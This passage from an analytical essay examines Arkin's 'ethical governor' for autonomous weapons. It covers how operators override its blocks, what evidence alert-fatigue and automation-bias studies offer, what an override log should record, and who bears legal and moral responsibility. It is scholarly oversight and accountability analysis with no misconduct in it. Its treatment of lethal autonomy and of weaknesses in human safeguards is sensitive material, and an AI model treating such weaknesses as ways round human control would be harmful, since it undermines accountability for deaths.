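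The closest test of a compulsory acknowledgement is a randomised trial by Strom and colleagues (2010), *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. It tested alerts about a risky combination of warfarin, which thins the blood, and common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Some of the 1,963 clinicians saw a passive alert, and others saw one that they had to answer. Requiring an answer had no detectable effect on prescribing, since 28 per cent of the passive alerts and 25 per cent of those requiring a response were followed by ten minutes in which the clinician did not reorder the drug, a difference well within chance.

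In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (2010), Strom and colleagues tested an alert that all but prevented clinicians from combining warfarin with a particular antibiotic. It succeeded 57 per cent of the time, against 13.5 per cent for the usual procedure, but they ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. This suggests that the difficulty of overriding the governor will matter more than the text on the screen, and that it will sometimes stop operators who are right to override.

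Requiring a reason for an override does not ensure that the reason is useful. Grizzle and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied six medical centres for US veterans. The software required prescribers to give a reason for overriding a critical alert, but many entries contained none. The researchers rated only 20 per cent of the reasons given for these overrides as useful to someone checking the order. If the governor had a reason field, someone would probably need to read each entry and be able to refuse the override if the reason was missing or made no sense.

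Browser warnings show something similar on a larger scale. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through 70 per cent of security certificate warnings, and Firefox users clicked through 33 per cent. In both browsers, users clicked through fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, so people do not ignore every warning. Getting past a certificate warning took more clicks in Firefox, but Akhawe and Felt did not think the extra effort explained the gap. Firefox also remembered users' exceptions, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings.

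People quickly pay less attention to a warning they see repeatedly. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply as early as the second viewing. It fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

This evidence applies better to the pre-mission screens than to the override. An operator who flies the same patrol every day would see much the same obligations each time, and would soon click through them as people do with certificate warnings. The prototype shows only the prohibitions that have changed, which is sensible in this respect, whatever its other faults. The obligations screen could similarly list changes since the last mission first.

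Overrides should be rare, so operators are less likely to get used to the warnings. But if a robot's controller proposed an attack on every enemy, as in the simulations, the governor would block attacks all the time. Ethical behavioural control would help by reducing bad proposals, which would keep the warnings uncommon enough for people to notice them.

Another difference is that a doctor can often monitor the patient and stop the drug, whereas nobody can recall a missile. An operator who overrides the governor also knows that lawyers will hear about it, which should make most people more careful than they are with a routine prescription. But a doctor usually knows the patient, while the operator may know the target only through the robot's sensors. I would be wary of applying any of the percentages to operators. A compulsory click seems likely to be a weak safeguard for them too, because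 clicking takes no more thought when the decision is serious.

### Accountability and the second person

Arkin's procedure also depends on people knowing that they will have to answer for what they do. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether this helps people who work with automation. They gave students simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes missed problems or gave wrong advice. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not reduce errors.

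However, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that imposing accountability on 25 professional pilots in a simulated flight had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. If the result holds, though, requiring a typed name may do little to make trained officers check more, because the conscientious ones would have checked anyway.

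These experiments concern people who trust automation too much. An operator who overrides the governor is going against one automated system but may be trusting another too much, because the robot's perception software has labelled the men as enemy soldiers and its controller has proposed to fire. Another operator might trust the governor too much and leave a mistaken block in place. Accountability for accuracy should help with both errors. Accountability for breaking a rule addresses only the first, and may make the second worse, because an operator who leaves the block in place doesn't have to sign anything.

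The evidence that a second person works as a safeguard is weak. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation had missed and to follow its wrong advice. The two-key rule may sharpen attention, because it requires a separate act from each person and gives the second person one question to consider instead of a whole flight to monitor. But it doesn't give the second person any new information if both are looking at the same picture from the same robot.

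Rank adds a further difficulty. In the helicopter case, according to the partial transcript on Arkin's slides, the pilot reported that the man was wounded. The other speaker, apparently a commander and possibly somewhere else, told him without hesitation to hit the man. The two-key rule would ideally involve an operator and a superior, and here those two agreed within moments. If the weapon had been a robot whose governor blocked the shot, they could have supplied both keys to override it.

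One case can't show how often this would happen, but the Surgeon General's survey gives some reason for concern. A third of marines and over a quarter of soldiers did not agree that their sergeants and officers had told them clearly not to mistreat noncombatants. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Withholding a key is easier than reporting a comrade, so these figures may overstate the problem, but they still suggest that people in these units were often reluctant to act against one another.

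An immediate superior shares the operator's mission and probably wants it to succeed. Someone outside the unit, such as a military lawyer, would be more independent, particularly if they saw the sensor images and the rule that blocked the weapon before hearing what the operator wanted to do. Military lawyers already help write the rules of engagement. But reaching one would take time, and the lawyer would know less about conditions on the ground than the people fighting there.

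The right second person may depend on the source of the block. If the block comes from an order, the useful second person is an officer who could change that order, who may not be the operator's immediate superior. If it comes from the law, the second person's job is to judge whether the robot has its facts wrong.

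## What the record contains and who receives it

Once two authorised people have agreed to override a block, the responsibility advisor logs the event and sends a message about it. In one place, Arkin and colleagues say the message goes to US military lawyers and unnamed "International Authorities". Elsewhere, they say an automatic notice goes immediately to "higher authorities", who later review whether the override was appropriate.

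Neither passage specifies any content beyond the fact of the override. The advisor sends the message when it accepts the override, before anyone fires, so the message cannot report whether the attack went ahead or whom it killed. Arkin's group does not say whether the log includes the warnings that the governor keeps giving the operator after an override. If the log omits them, an investigator might never learn that the operator saw a warning and fired anyway.

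The group wants the record partly as a deterrent. They expect operators to think harder about an override if they know news of "potentially illegal force" will reach the authorities at once. The deterrent depends on operators believing somebody will read the message and act on it. But an automatic message has an advantage over ordinary reporting, because no soldier has to decide to send it. Pentagon policy already requires troops to report suspected violations of the laws of war, yet in the Surgeon General's survey many soldiers and marines would not commit to reporting a comrade.

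The record is also supposed to leave a trail to the people responsible. Arkin and colleagues admit that such trails are hard to follow even when humans commit the crime. They think a robot that does not learn could make this easier, because investigators can inspect its explicit facts and rules. A robot built today might have explicit rules, but labels such as "combatant" would probably come from a trained neural network. An investigator could read the label without finding out why the software had applied it.

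### What an investigator would need

To judge an override, an investigator has to establish what was happening on the ground and what the two key-holders knew about it. The 2009 report requires the software or its users to handle much of this information but rarely requires the log to include it.

| Evidence | What it would help to settle | What the 2009 report specifies |
|---|---|---|
| The override itself | Whether anyone lifted a block | A log entry and a message |
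| Sensor images, target label and certainty value | Whether the robot had its facts right | Nothing about keeping them with the log |
| Rules in force, with versions and authors | Whether the block came from law, an order or a bad formula | Developers must accept responsibility for the rules they write, but the log need not name them |
| The exact screen shown | What the operator could have read | The screen's general content, but no saved copy |
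| The time available and the time taken | Whether the operator could have read it | Nothing |
| Both key-holders' identities and messages | Who decided, and who went first | The advisor must validate both messages, but the log need not keep them |
| Orders received | Whether the operator was obeying someone | Nothing |
| Warnings after the override | Whether the operator ignored new information | A display to the operator, with no stated duty to save it |
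| The outcome | Who died and what the attack damaged | Nothing |

The rules would be fairly easy to preserve. Arkin's group allows the ethical adaptor to change them between missions, but does not allow changes through learning during a mission. A copy saved at take-off would therefore cover the flight, as long as the log also recorded any rule that an override had lifted. Recording who wrote the rules would take more work, because the prototype's rules have no field for an author, a version number or a date.

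According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. The history of a governor's rules could be recorded in the same way.

The times in the record need careful interpretation. If the screen contains 150 words, an operator reading 240 words a minute would need about 38 seconds to read it, so a tick after four seconds means the operator did not read it all. The operator may still have known the rule from training. The time available is harder to establish than the time taken, because an investigator would need to know how soon the target was likely to move and what the operator believed about that.

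### Different findings from the same entry

Suppose two people override the block in the cemetery scenario, the aircraft drops a bomb, and villagers say mourners are among the dead. A bare entry might give the time and read "Cultural Proximity Prohibition overridden, operator accepted". Anyone who saw only that entry would probably conclude that the operator had knowingly attacked a protected site.

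A full record could make the operator look worse than the bare entry suggests, and may give the superior a partial defence. For example, the images might show headstones and unarmed people around an open grave. The record might also show that the operator spent two minutes on the text of the rule, then sent the superior a request that left out the funeral.

But the images might instead show a walled field with no graves, where armed men are unloading rockets from a truck. The robot's map was wrong, and the operator had reported the error that morning, so overriding the block broke no rule about cemeteries. The investigator would still have to explain the villagers' deaths, but would now examine the target labels and the estimate of collateral damage.

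In another version, the graves are real, but the superior's message came first and contained an order to fire. The operator had nine seconds, and the screen showed only the rule's short title. The investigator would look mainly at the superior and at whoever approved a screen that showed so little, yet the bare entry would be the same as in every other version.

The choice of weapon could also matter. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the retired US Air Force general David Deptula describes commanding the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. He ordered strikes with inert bombs, which contain no explosive, on air-defence weapons that Iraq had placed near protected sites. He says attacking them with explosive weapons would have been illegal. An investigator would therefore want to know what other weapons the aircraft was carrying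 and whether the software had offered them.

Even a full record leaves room for argument. A protected site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, and aerial images may not show whether men in a cemetery are burying someone or preparing an attack. If the perception software mistook mourners for soldiers, every later log entry would repeat the mistake, and many entries would appear to support the operator's account even though they all relied on the same set of sensors. Witnesses, hospital records and images from other aircraft would be a better check.

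### Flight recorders and the ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka propose that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store what the robot senses and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could work out how and why the robot caused an accident. Arkin's log begins with an override, whereas an ethical black box would also record the minutes before it and any attacks made without an override.

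Airliners also carry a cockpit voice recorder, but Arkin's design has no equivalent. In the helicopter case, the recording included voices, so outsiders know that someone told the pilot to hit the wounded man. A log of ticks and trigger pulls would have recorded the shots but not the instruction.

Under international civil aviation rules, accident investigations exist to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and the rules restrict the use of voice recordings for other purposes. Arkin's message, by contrast, goes straight to lawyers. People who expect a recording to be used to convict them may say less on it, or decide by telephone before they use the console.

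The US Air Force deals with this conflict by running two investigations after a serious crash. One is meant to find safety lessons, and its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality. The other gathers evidence for legal use. Overrides could be investigated the same way, with both investigations receiving the sensor data but only the safety investigation receiving confidential explanations. But whether an act is a war crime often depends on what someone knew and intended, and the legal investigation would lack the explanations, which may be the best evidence of that.

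### Custody, secrecy and foreign recipients

Arkin and colleagues do not say who stores the log, how long it must be kept, or who can alter it. The evidence would probably be split at first between a ground station and the aircraft. The ground station would handle the messages carrying the two keys, since both must come from outside the aircraft, while the aircraft might hold the only full-quality images. A crash could destroy those images, and the unit under investigation might control the ground station's records.

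Engineers have a standard way to expose tampering. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the file. Each log entry can include the fingerprint of the one before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the fingerprint after entry n. Altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so an outsider needs to hold a recent fingerprint. Arkin's immediate message would be a convenient way to deliver it. The outsider could later check the log against that fingerprint and wouldn't need to see any secret material until then. The method can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it, or force a government to hand over the log.

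Contractors might also have access to the software behind the log. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help against a supplier secretly changing the rules, but not against a change that the military itself wants to hide.

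Much of a full record would probably be secret, since it would include sensor images and rules of engagement. Military lawyers with clearance could read a secret log, but the families of the dead could not. Some of that secrecy would be unnecessary. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes an August 2026 notice in which the Air Force blamed outdated programs for high error rates and frequent overclassification, and reported a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. In October the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered a trial of AI tools for classifying and declassifying material.

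Sending the record abroad is the least plausible part of the design. A government has little reason to give a foreign body evidence against its own soldiers before its own lawyers have studied it. The American Service-Members' Protection Act of 2002 also restricts US cooperation with the International Criminal Court and forbids the transfer of classified information to it. Afghanistan had joined the court by 2003, so the court could have claimed jurisdiction over a strike on the real cemetery in 2006, and Washington would refuse to send anything in such a case.

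Governments might find it easier to lodge fingerprints with a neutral holder, and could even benefit from doing so. The court generally leaves a case alone if a state is genuinely investigating it, and a log that outsiders could verify would help the state show that its investigation used the original evidence.

### Whether the acknowledgement can convict its author

An operator who ticks a box next to a violated rule seems to confess before acting. Article 31 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs American service members, forbids compelling anyone to incriminate himself and requires a warning before a suspect is questioned. No court appears to have decided how Article 31 would apply to a weapon that requires an acknowledgement before it fires.

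A prosecutor could argue that ticking the box to accept responsibility is part of the act, much like a radio call during an attack. The prosecutor could add that nobody suspected the operator of a crime at that point, and that the operator could have avoided the question by leaving the block in place. The defence could answer that the military built a machine to extract admissions and send them to its lawyers. That argument would be stronger if a superior had ordered the override. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the US Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using statements that police officers had made under threat of losing their jobs, and an operator who faced punishment for refusing to tick the box might rely on the same reasoning.

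The wording of the box could reduce the problem. The operator could confirm a fact about the screen, such as "I have seen the warning about the cemetery", rather than a legal conclusion, such as "I accept that this attack is unlawful", which may be wrong if the map is wrong. A prosecutor with the images, the times and both key messages would have less need of a confession anyway.

### What US policy requires

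US policy on such weapons is mainly in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012. The department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, a memorandum from President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year. WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) described the 2023 version as current then. The deadline passed on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued a new text, so the requirements may have changed.

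The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. It also adopts the principle that military AI should be "traceable", meaning that personnel should understand the technology and how developers built it, with auditable methods, data sources and design documents. The directive provides for data collection after initial operational testing, mainly to check that later changes have not weakened safety features. It does not expressly require a log of attacks or overrides, though a careful programme office might decide that these provisions call for a log of each attack.

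The directive is more specific about stopping a weapon. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the department must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If an autonomous weapon is classed as operator-supervised, the operator must be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but not every autonomous weapon has to be of this type. The directive does not provide for an override to fire. It mainly covers unintended attacks, and an override to fire would be a deliberate decision by two people, who would still have to obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

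A system can have excellent design documents and still keep no record of an attack that killed someone. Deptula therefore claims too much, at least about records, when he argues that the directive and the Pentagon's principles already supply the kind of limits that other countries want from a treaty.

Practice also varies. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, an office that has not planned any monitoring is unlikely to have planned a detailed log.

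The need for a record may grow. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The department says humans currently remain in charge of every decision. If that changes, an investigator will need to know what the human monitor could see and whether there was time to intervene.

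### The UN talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In 2019 its members endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines, but the principle does not require anyone to keep evidence of those decisions.

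On 5 September 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a non-binding text that could become the basis for international rules. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States had sought flexibility on points including human judgment. The group did not publish the text at the time, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), so its exact wording on accountability is uncertain.

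The most detailed account comes from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a binding treaty. Its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the final text affirms the need for human control and judgment but drops earlier references to traceability and explainability. It blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The final text also omits design and development, where negotiators might have dealt with the people who write a governor's rules. If this account is right, the text has no explicit basis for requiring a log, though a state could still argue that nobody can demonstrate human control over an attack without one.

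In November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The experts could use the two years to restore traceability and decide which international body, if any, should receive a report like Arkin's.

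## What accepting responsibility changes in morality and law

Arkin's acceptance procedure was meant to answer philosophers who held that nobody could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly. Their argument is about machines acting on their own, whereas an override is a human decision. The procedure therefore has to deal with both attacks that the governor blocked but people ordered anyway and attacks that the governor allowed.

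### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they sufficiently control, which requires that they know the relevant facts, decide freely and have a real alternative. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the manual, which specifies what the machine will do. By using the machine as specified, the operator signals that they accept responsibility for the results. For example, someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

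Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to do so. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it gathered after landing. Some machines learn by trial and error while in use, so their designers have to allow mistakes. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines, which leaves cases where nobody has enough control to be responsible.

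In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he finds no such person in this case.

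The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system sometimes picks the wrong target. Even if they did not, a machine that learns will make choices they could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown children do. A commanding officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

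Sparrow writes at one point that someone should "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible", for a decision to kill. Any willing officer can accept responsibility by signing a form. But Sparrow's argument depends on the second condition, because he objects that holding the officer responsible would be unjust.

### Arkin's reply

Arkin and colleagues answer Matthias by excluding the kind of learning that worried him from the robot's ethical components. The governor's rules are explicit, and Matthias says that people can inspect and correct explicit rules. If the adaptor changes any of these rules between missions, the advisor notifies the operator before the next mission. The operator therefore has something like Matthias's manual.

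This works for the rules but not for the facts the governor applies them to. If the perception software labels villagers as soldiers, neither the operator nor the programmer could have found that mistake by reading the rules.

Arkin's group responds to Sparrow by pointing out that cruise missiles and the Phalanx naval gun already use lethal force with some autonomy, and that people don't generally consider them unethical. Sparrow would agree about the missiles, which he thinks raise no new ethical question. The group's main reply is that responsibility can be assigned if people explicitly accept it at every stage. Commanders authorise the mission, the people who override a block accept responsibility for the override, and those who write the rules and translate them into code accept responsibility for their work. The group also wants a check that only military personnel are in charge. It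 concedes that expecting the advisor to solve every problem would be naive.

The group applies the defence of superior orders to a robot that acts within its rules. By the group's account of the Nuremberg trials, a soldier who used this defence also had to have believed that the act was permissible and the only morally reasonable course. A robot with inspectable beliefs could easily be shown to meet these conditions, so responsibility would return to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it.

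For an override, the group instead claims that the robot becomes an extension of the soldier and that its operators "must accept all responsibility for their actions". Few people would object if this means that operators answer fully for their own decisions. But if it means that nobody else answers for anything, it contradicts the group's own list of people who accept responsibility and its statement that a subordinate's defence does not absolve whoever gave the order.

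### After an override

The responsibility gap argument is weakest here. Suppose two officers read the warning about the cemetery, look at the images and override the block. They knew why the governor had blocked the attack and could have left the block in place, and unless somebody coerced them, they decided freely. Because the governor would have held fire, they are taking the blame for their own choice rather than the machine's.

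People who accept responsibility for an override may still depend on the robot for their facts. Sparrow gives the example of fighter pilots whose computers turn radar data into icons marked friend or foe, and asks whether we can still hold a pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. The officers at the cemetery knew about the graves, but if the robot had labelled villagers as fighters, they might not have known that they were killing civilians. They would be responsible for deciding to attack and for how carefully they checked. Whether they were also to blame for killing civilians would depend on what reason they had to doubt the label.

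Calling the robot an extension of the soldier doesn't show how much the officers controlled. If they choose the men, the weapon and the moment of release, the robot is a tool, much as a rifle is. If the robot chooses the bomb, or moves on to another group of men while the override is still in force, it makes decisions the officers did not make. The officers are still responsible for switching off a safeguard without limiting what the robot could do next, but that is a different wrong from choosing to bomb the second group.

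### After an attack the governor permitted

Suppose the men walk out of the cemetery into open ground, and a crowd of villagers comes the same way. The robot labels the villagers as soldiers, the governor permits an attack, and nobody overrides it. The only acceptance of responsibility on record is the name the operator typed before take-off.

If the operator knew from tests that the robot mislabels one crowd in fifty, sending it over a populated district meant taking a known risk. That is close to Sparrow's artillery case. But if the robot had passed every test, and failed here because low sun made the villagers' tools look like rifles, the operator had no reason to expect the error, although the record would show the same typed name. If the testers should have tried those conditions, they were negligent. If nobody could reasonably have thought of them, the deaths were an accident, even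 though the operator signed for them.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which someone of high military or political standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. *Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018) recounts their argument that blame and punishment are fair because this person has voluntarily traded some freedom for the prestige of the position. If nobody will accept this responsibility, nobody should deploy the robots.

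Consent answers part of Sparrow's complaint about fairness. A minister who signed could owe the families an explanation and compensation, and might have to resign, much as someone who guarantees a loan owes the money if the borrower defaults. But agreeing beforehand to go to prison for a killing does not make a person guilty of it, so signing would not make the minister a murderer. The proposal also differs from Arkin's prototype in who signs. A minister can refuse, whereas the operator who types a name may be a junior soldier under orders to fly the mission.

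Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, denies that holding commanders responsible is unfair, or at least that the unfairness matters much ("So much the worse for fairness"). His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old Iraqi girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but his unit kept him on duty. Schieman argues that Green's leaders were to blame for letting a man who could not kill discriminately carry a weapon, and that commanders would likewise be to blame for misusing a robot with limited moral abilities.

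He also describes the Captor, an American naval mine that released a torpedo when it identified a contact as a Soviet submarine. The mine would sometimes have been wrong, so commanders had a duty to put it where a mistake was unlikely to kill civilians. This seems the right model for a robot with known limits. It helps less with a robot that has shown no sign of trouble, as in the low-sun example, where the operator had no warning, unlike Green's leaders, who had plenty.

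The accountability gap that remains covers blameless accidents, which have always happened in war. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that gaps created by autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those that exist with human soldiers, whose honest mistakes are not crimes either. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and questions whether anyone can compare the two cleanly. Unlike one soldier's mistake, an unforeseen flaw in perception software is present in every aircraft that runs it, so it could kill people in several places before anyone noticed. Once commanders knew about the flaw, they could no longer call further deaths from it accidents.

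Sparrow's objection is therefore weaker than it first appears when applied to the robot Arkin describes. People choose the classes of target beforehand and the rules stay fixed during the flight, so the robot is more like a guided missile than Sparrow's vengeful aircraft. But the typed name has little to do with this, because officers are responsible to the extent that they knew the risks and could limit them, whether or not they sign.

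### What a criminal court would need

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is convenient for testing the legal effect of a signature because it sets out the main requirements clearly. The United States has not joined the treaty and would normally try its own soldiers by court martial.

Unless another provision says otherwise, Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read the awareness test as requiring virtual certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is generally not enough. An operator who accepts before a mission that the robot might hit civilians has acknowledged a risk, so if the robot then kills villagers by mistake, their recorded acceptance does not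 establish the intent required for a war crime. American military law is broader because it also punishes deaths caused by culpable negligence.

After an override, the acknowledgement can help prove knowledge. It shows that the officer saw the warning, though not that the officer believed it. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge, so an officer who sincerely thought the map was wrong may have a defence. An officer who knew the facts but thought the law allowed the attack usually has no defence.

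Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that these requirements would leave many deaths unpunished. A robot cannot form criminal intent, and a commander who did not foresee its attack lacks intent too. Harvard Law School, whose human rights clinic co-published the report, says in its summary that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability. The report makes an exception for people who deliberately use an autonomous weapon to commit a crime, which would include someone who knowingly overrides a correct legal block.

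The British government says there is no gap in how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, according to a submission quoted in *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*. This is compatible with much of what Human Rights Watch argues, because the law can bind a state and make it answerable for a wrongful attack even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

Accepting responsibility cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. The protection belongs to the civilians, and two officers cannot waive it by agreeing to take the consequences. Acceptance can, however, identify a decision-maker and create a duty to explain. That has some value even without a conviction. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and the reasons for it.

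### Superiors and subordinates

An operator may argue that a superior ordered the override. Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows this defence to a war crimes charge only if the operator had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Arkin and colleagues quote a similar rule from American military doctrine, under which the defence fails if the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

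The governor's warning therefore has a legal effect that Arkin's group does not discuss. An operator who has ticked a box beside "laws of war" will find it harder to claim ignorance. That defence would be stronger if the governor often gave false warnings, because the operator could then say that the superior's assurance seemed more reliable than the warning.

A superior who orders an unlawful override, or turns the second key, takes part in the crime directly. Those further up may face command responsibility, which concerns failures to control subordinates. Schieman traces the modern standard to the trial of General Yamashita, whom the United States executed after the Second World War for failing to stop his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be responsible for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control if the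 commander knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or repress them or refer them for investigation.

Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A robot that mistakes villagers for soldiers has not committed one, which is why Human Rights Watch thinks the doctrine would often fail to apply. With an unlawful override, the operator can be that subordinate, because a person can commit a crime.

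A senior commander who learns of a suspicious override through Arkin's automatic message and does nothing could then no longer claim not to have known. The message would arrive too late to prevent a quick attack, but it could oblige the commander to start an investigation or to stop the unit from doing the same thing the next day. Schieman notes that US military law has no specific provision for command responsibility, so a charge against an American officer would probably take another form, such as dereliction of duty.

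### Why one signature does not use up responsibility

An operator who accepts responsibility does not reduce anyone else's blame. When two people plan a murder and carry it out together, each is guilty of the whole murder, and a confession by one doesn't make the other less guilty. Compensation generally works differently. If a court awards a family a fixed sum, whatever one defendant pays reduces what the others owe.

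The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) explains this through joint action. People act jointly when each does their part, believing that together they will bring about an end they all share and that none would have without the others. Each is responsible for that part and, jointly with the others, for the outcome. He gives the example of a drone strike on a man planting a roadside bomb. A soldier reports the man, a drone crew studies the images, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. All of them are morally responsible for the killing, even if the military's rules make only the commander answerable for it.

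The two-key rule fits this definition well. Neither key works alone, and each holder turns one to help make the attack possible. Neither the superior who approved the attack nor the operator who pulled the trigger can use the other's part as an excuse. Miller holds that a superior's authority does not necessarily cancel a subordinate's responsibility, though he would generally punish commanders more heavily. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also draws on the chain of command to answer Sparrow.

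Not everyone who contributed acted jointly with the officers. The programmer who wrote the cemetery rule did not share their aim, and the rule was an obstacle to it. An engineer who knew that the perception software confused mourners with fighters but said nothing did not share it either. The engineer is to blame for a separate wrong, and the officers' acceptance of responsibility does not change that. Schieman similarly argues that Green's commanders would have been negligent even if Green had never killed the family.

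Miller adds that institutions can create responsibilities by redesigning jobs. An army could give a named officer the duty to examine every override request, and the officer would then answer for failures that nobody previously had a duty to prevent. But the duty would be fair only if the officer had enough time and information to carry it out and the power to refuse requests. Otherwise, the officer would do little more than sign them.

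### Whether the law forbade the cemetery strike

The cemetery where the Taliban gathered was probably not protected cultural property, though Arkin and colleagues say the laws of war ruled out an attack for that reason. The main treaty on cultural property, the Hague Convention of 1954, protects property "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people", and an ordinary village cemetery would rarely qualify. (The United States had signed the convention by 2006 but did not ratify it until 2009.) Other rules protect religious buildings and historic monuments that are not military objectives. A cemetery may contain a protected shrine, but the open ground around the graves is not a building.

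Burial places can have this protection. In 2016 the International Criminal Court sentenced Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi to nine years in prison for his part in attacks on historic mausoleums and a mosque in Timbuktu. But those attackers meant to destroy the monuments, while the American aircraft would have targeted the men. Any broken headstones would have counted as incidental damage to civilian property, which an attacker has to weigh against the military gain.

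Attending a funeral did not make the fighters immune from attack either. The United States considers members of an enemy armed group lawful targets even when they are not fighting, unless they have surrendered or are out of action through wounds or sickness. The International Committee of the Red Cross would limit this to members whose continuing role is to fight. On either view, the hardest legal question is who else was there. If everyone in the photograph was a fighter, the strike was probably lawful. If villagers were among them, the expected civilian deaths might have been excessive, and the law would then have forbidden the attack wherever it took place.

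The ban on firing into the cemetery therefore probably came from the rules of engagement, as NBC reported. In that case, if an officer with authority to change the order had overridden the ban, the override would have been a lawful exception. If the operator and an immediate superior had overridden it without that authority, they would have committed disobedience, which a court martial can punish, but not a war crime. The prototype would still have displayed a warning that they were breaking the laws of war and required them to tick the box accepting responsibility, but ticking it would not have made a lawful attack a war crime.

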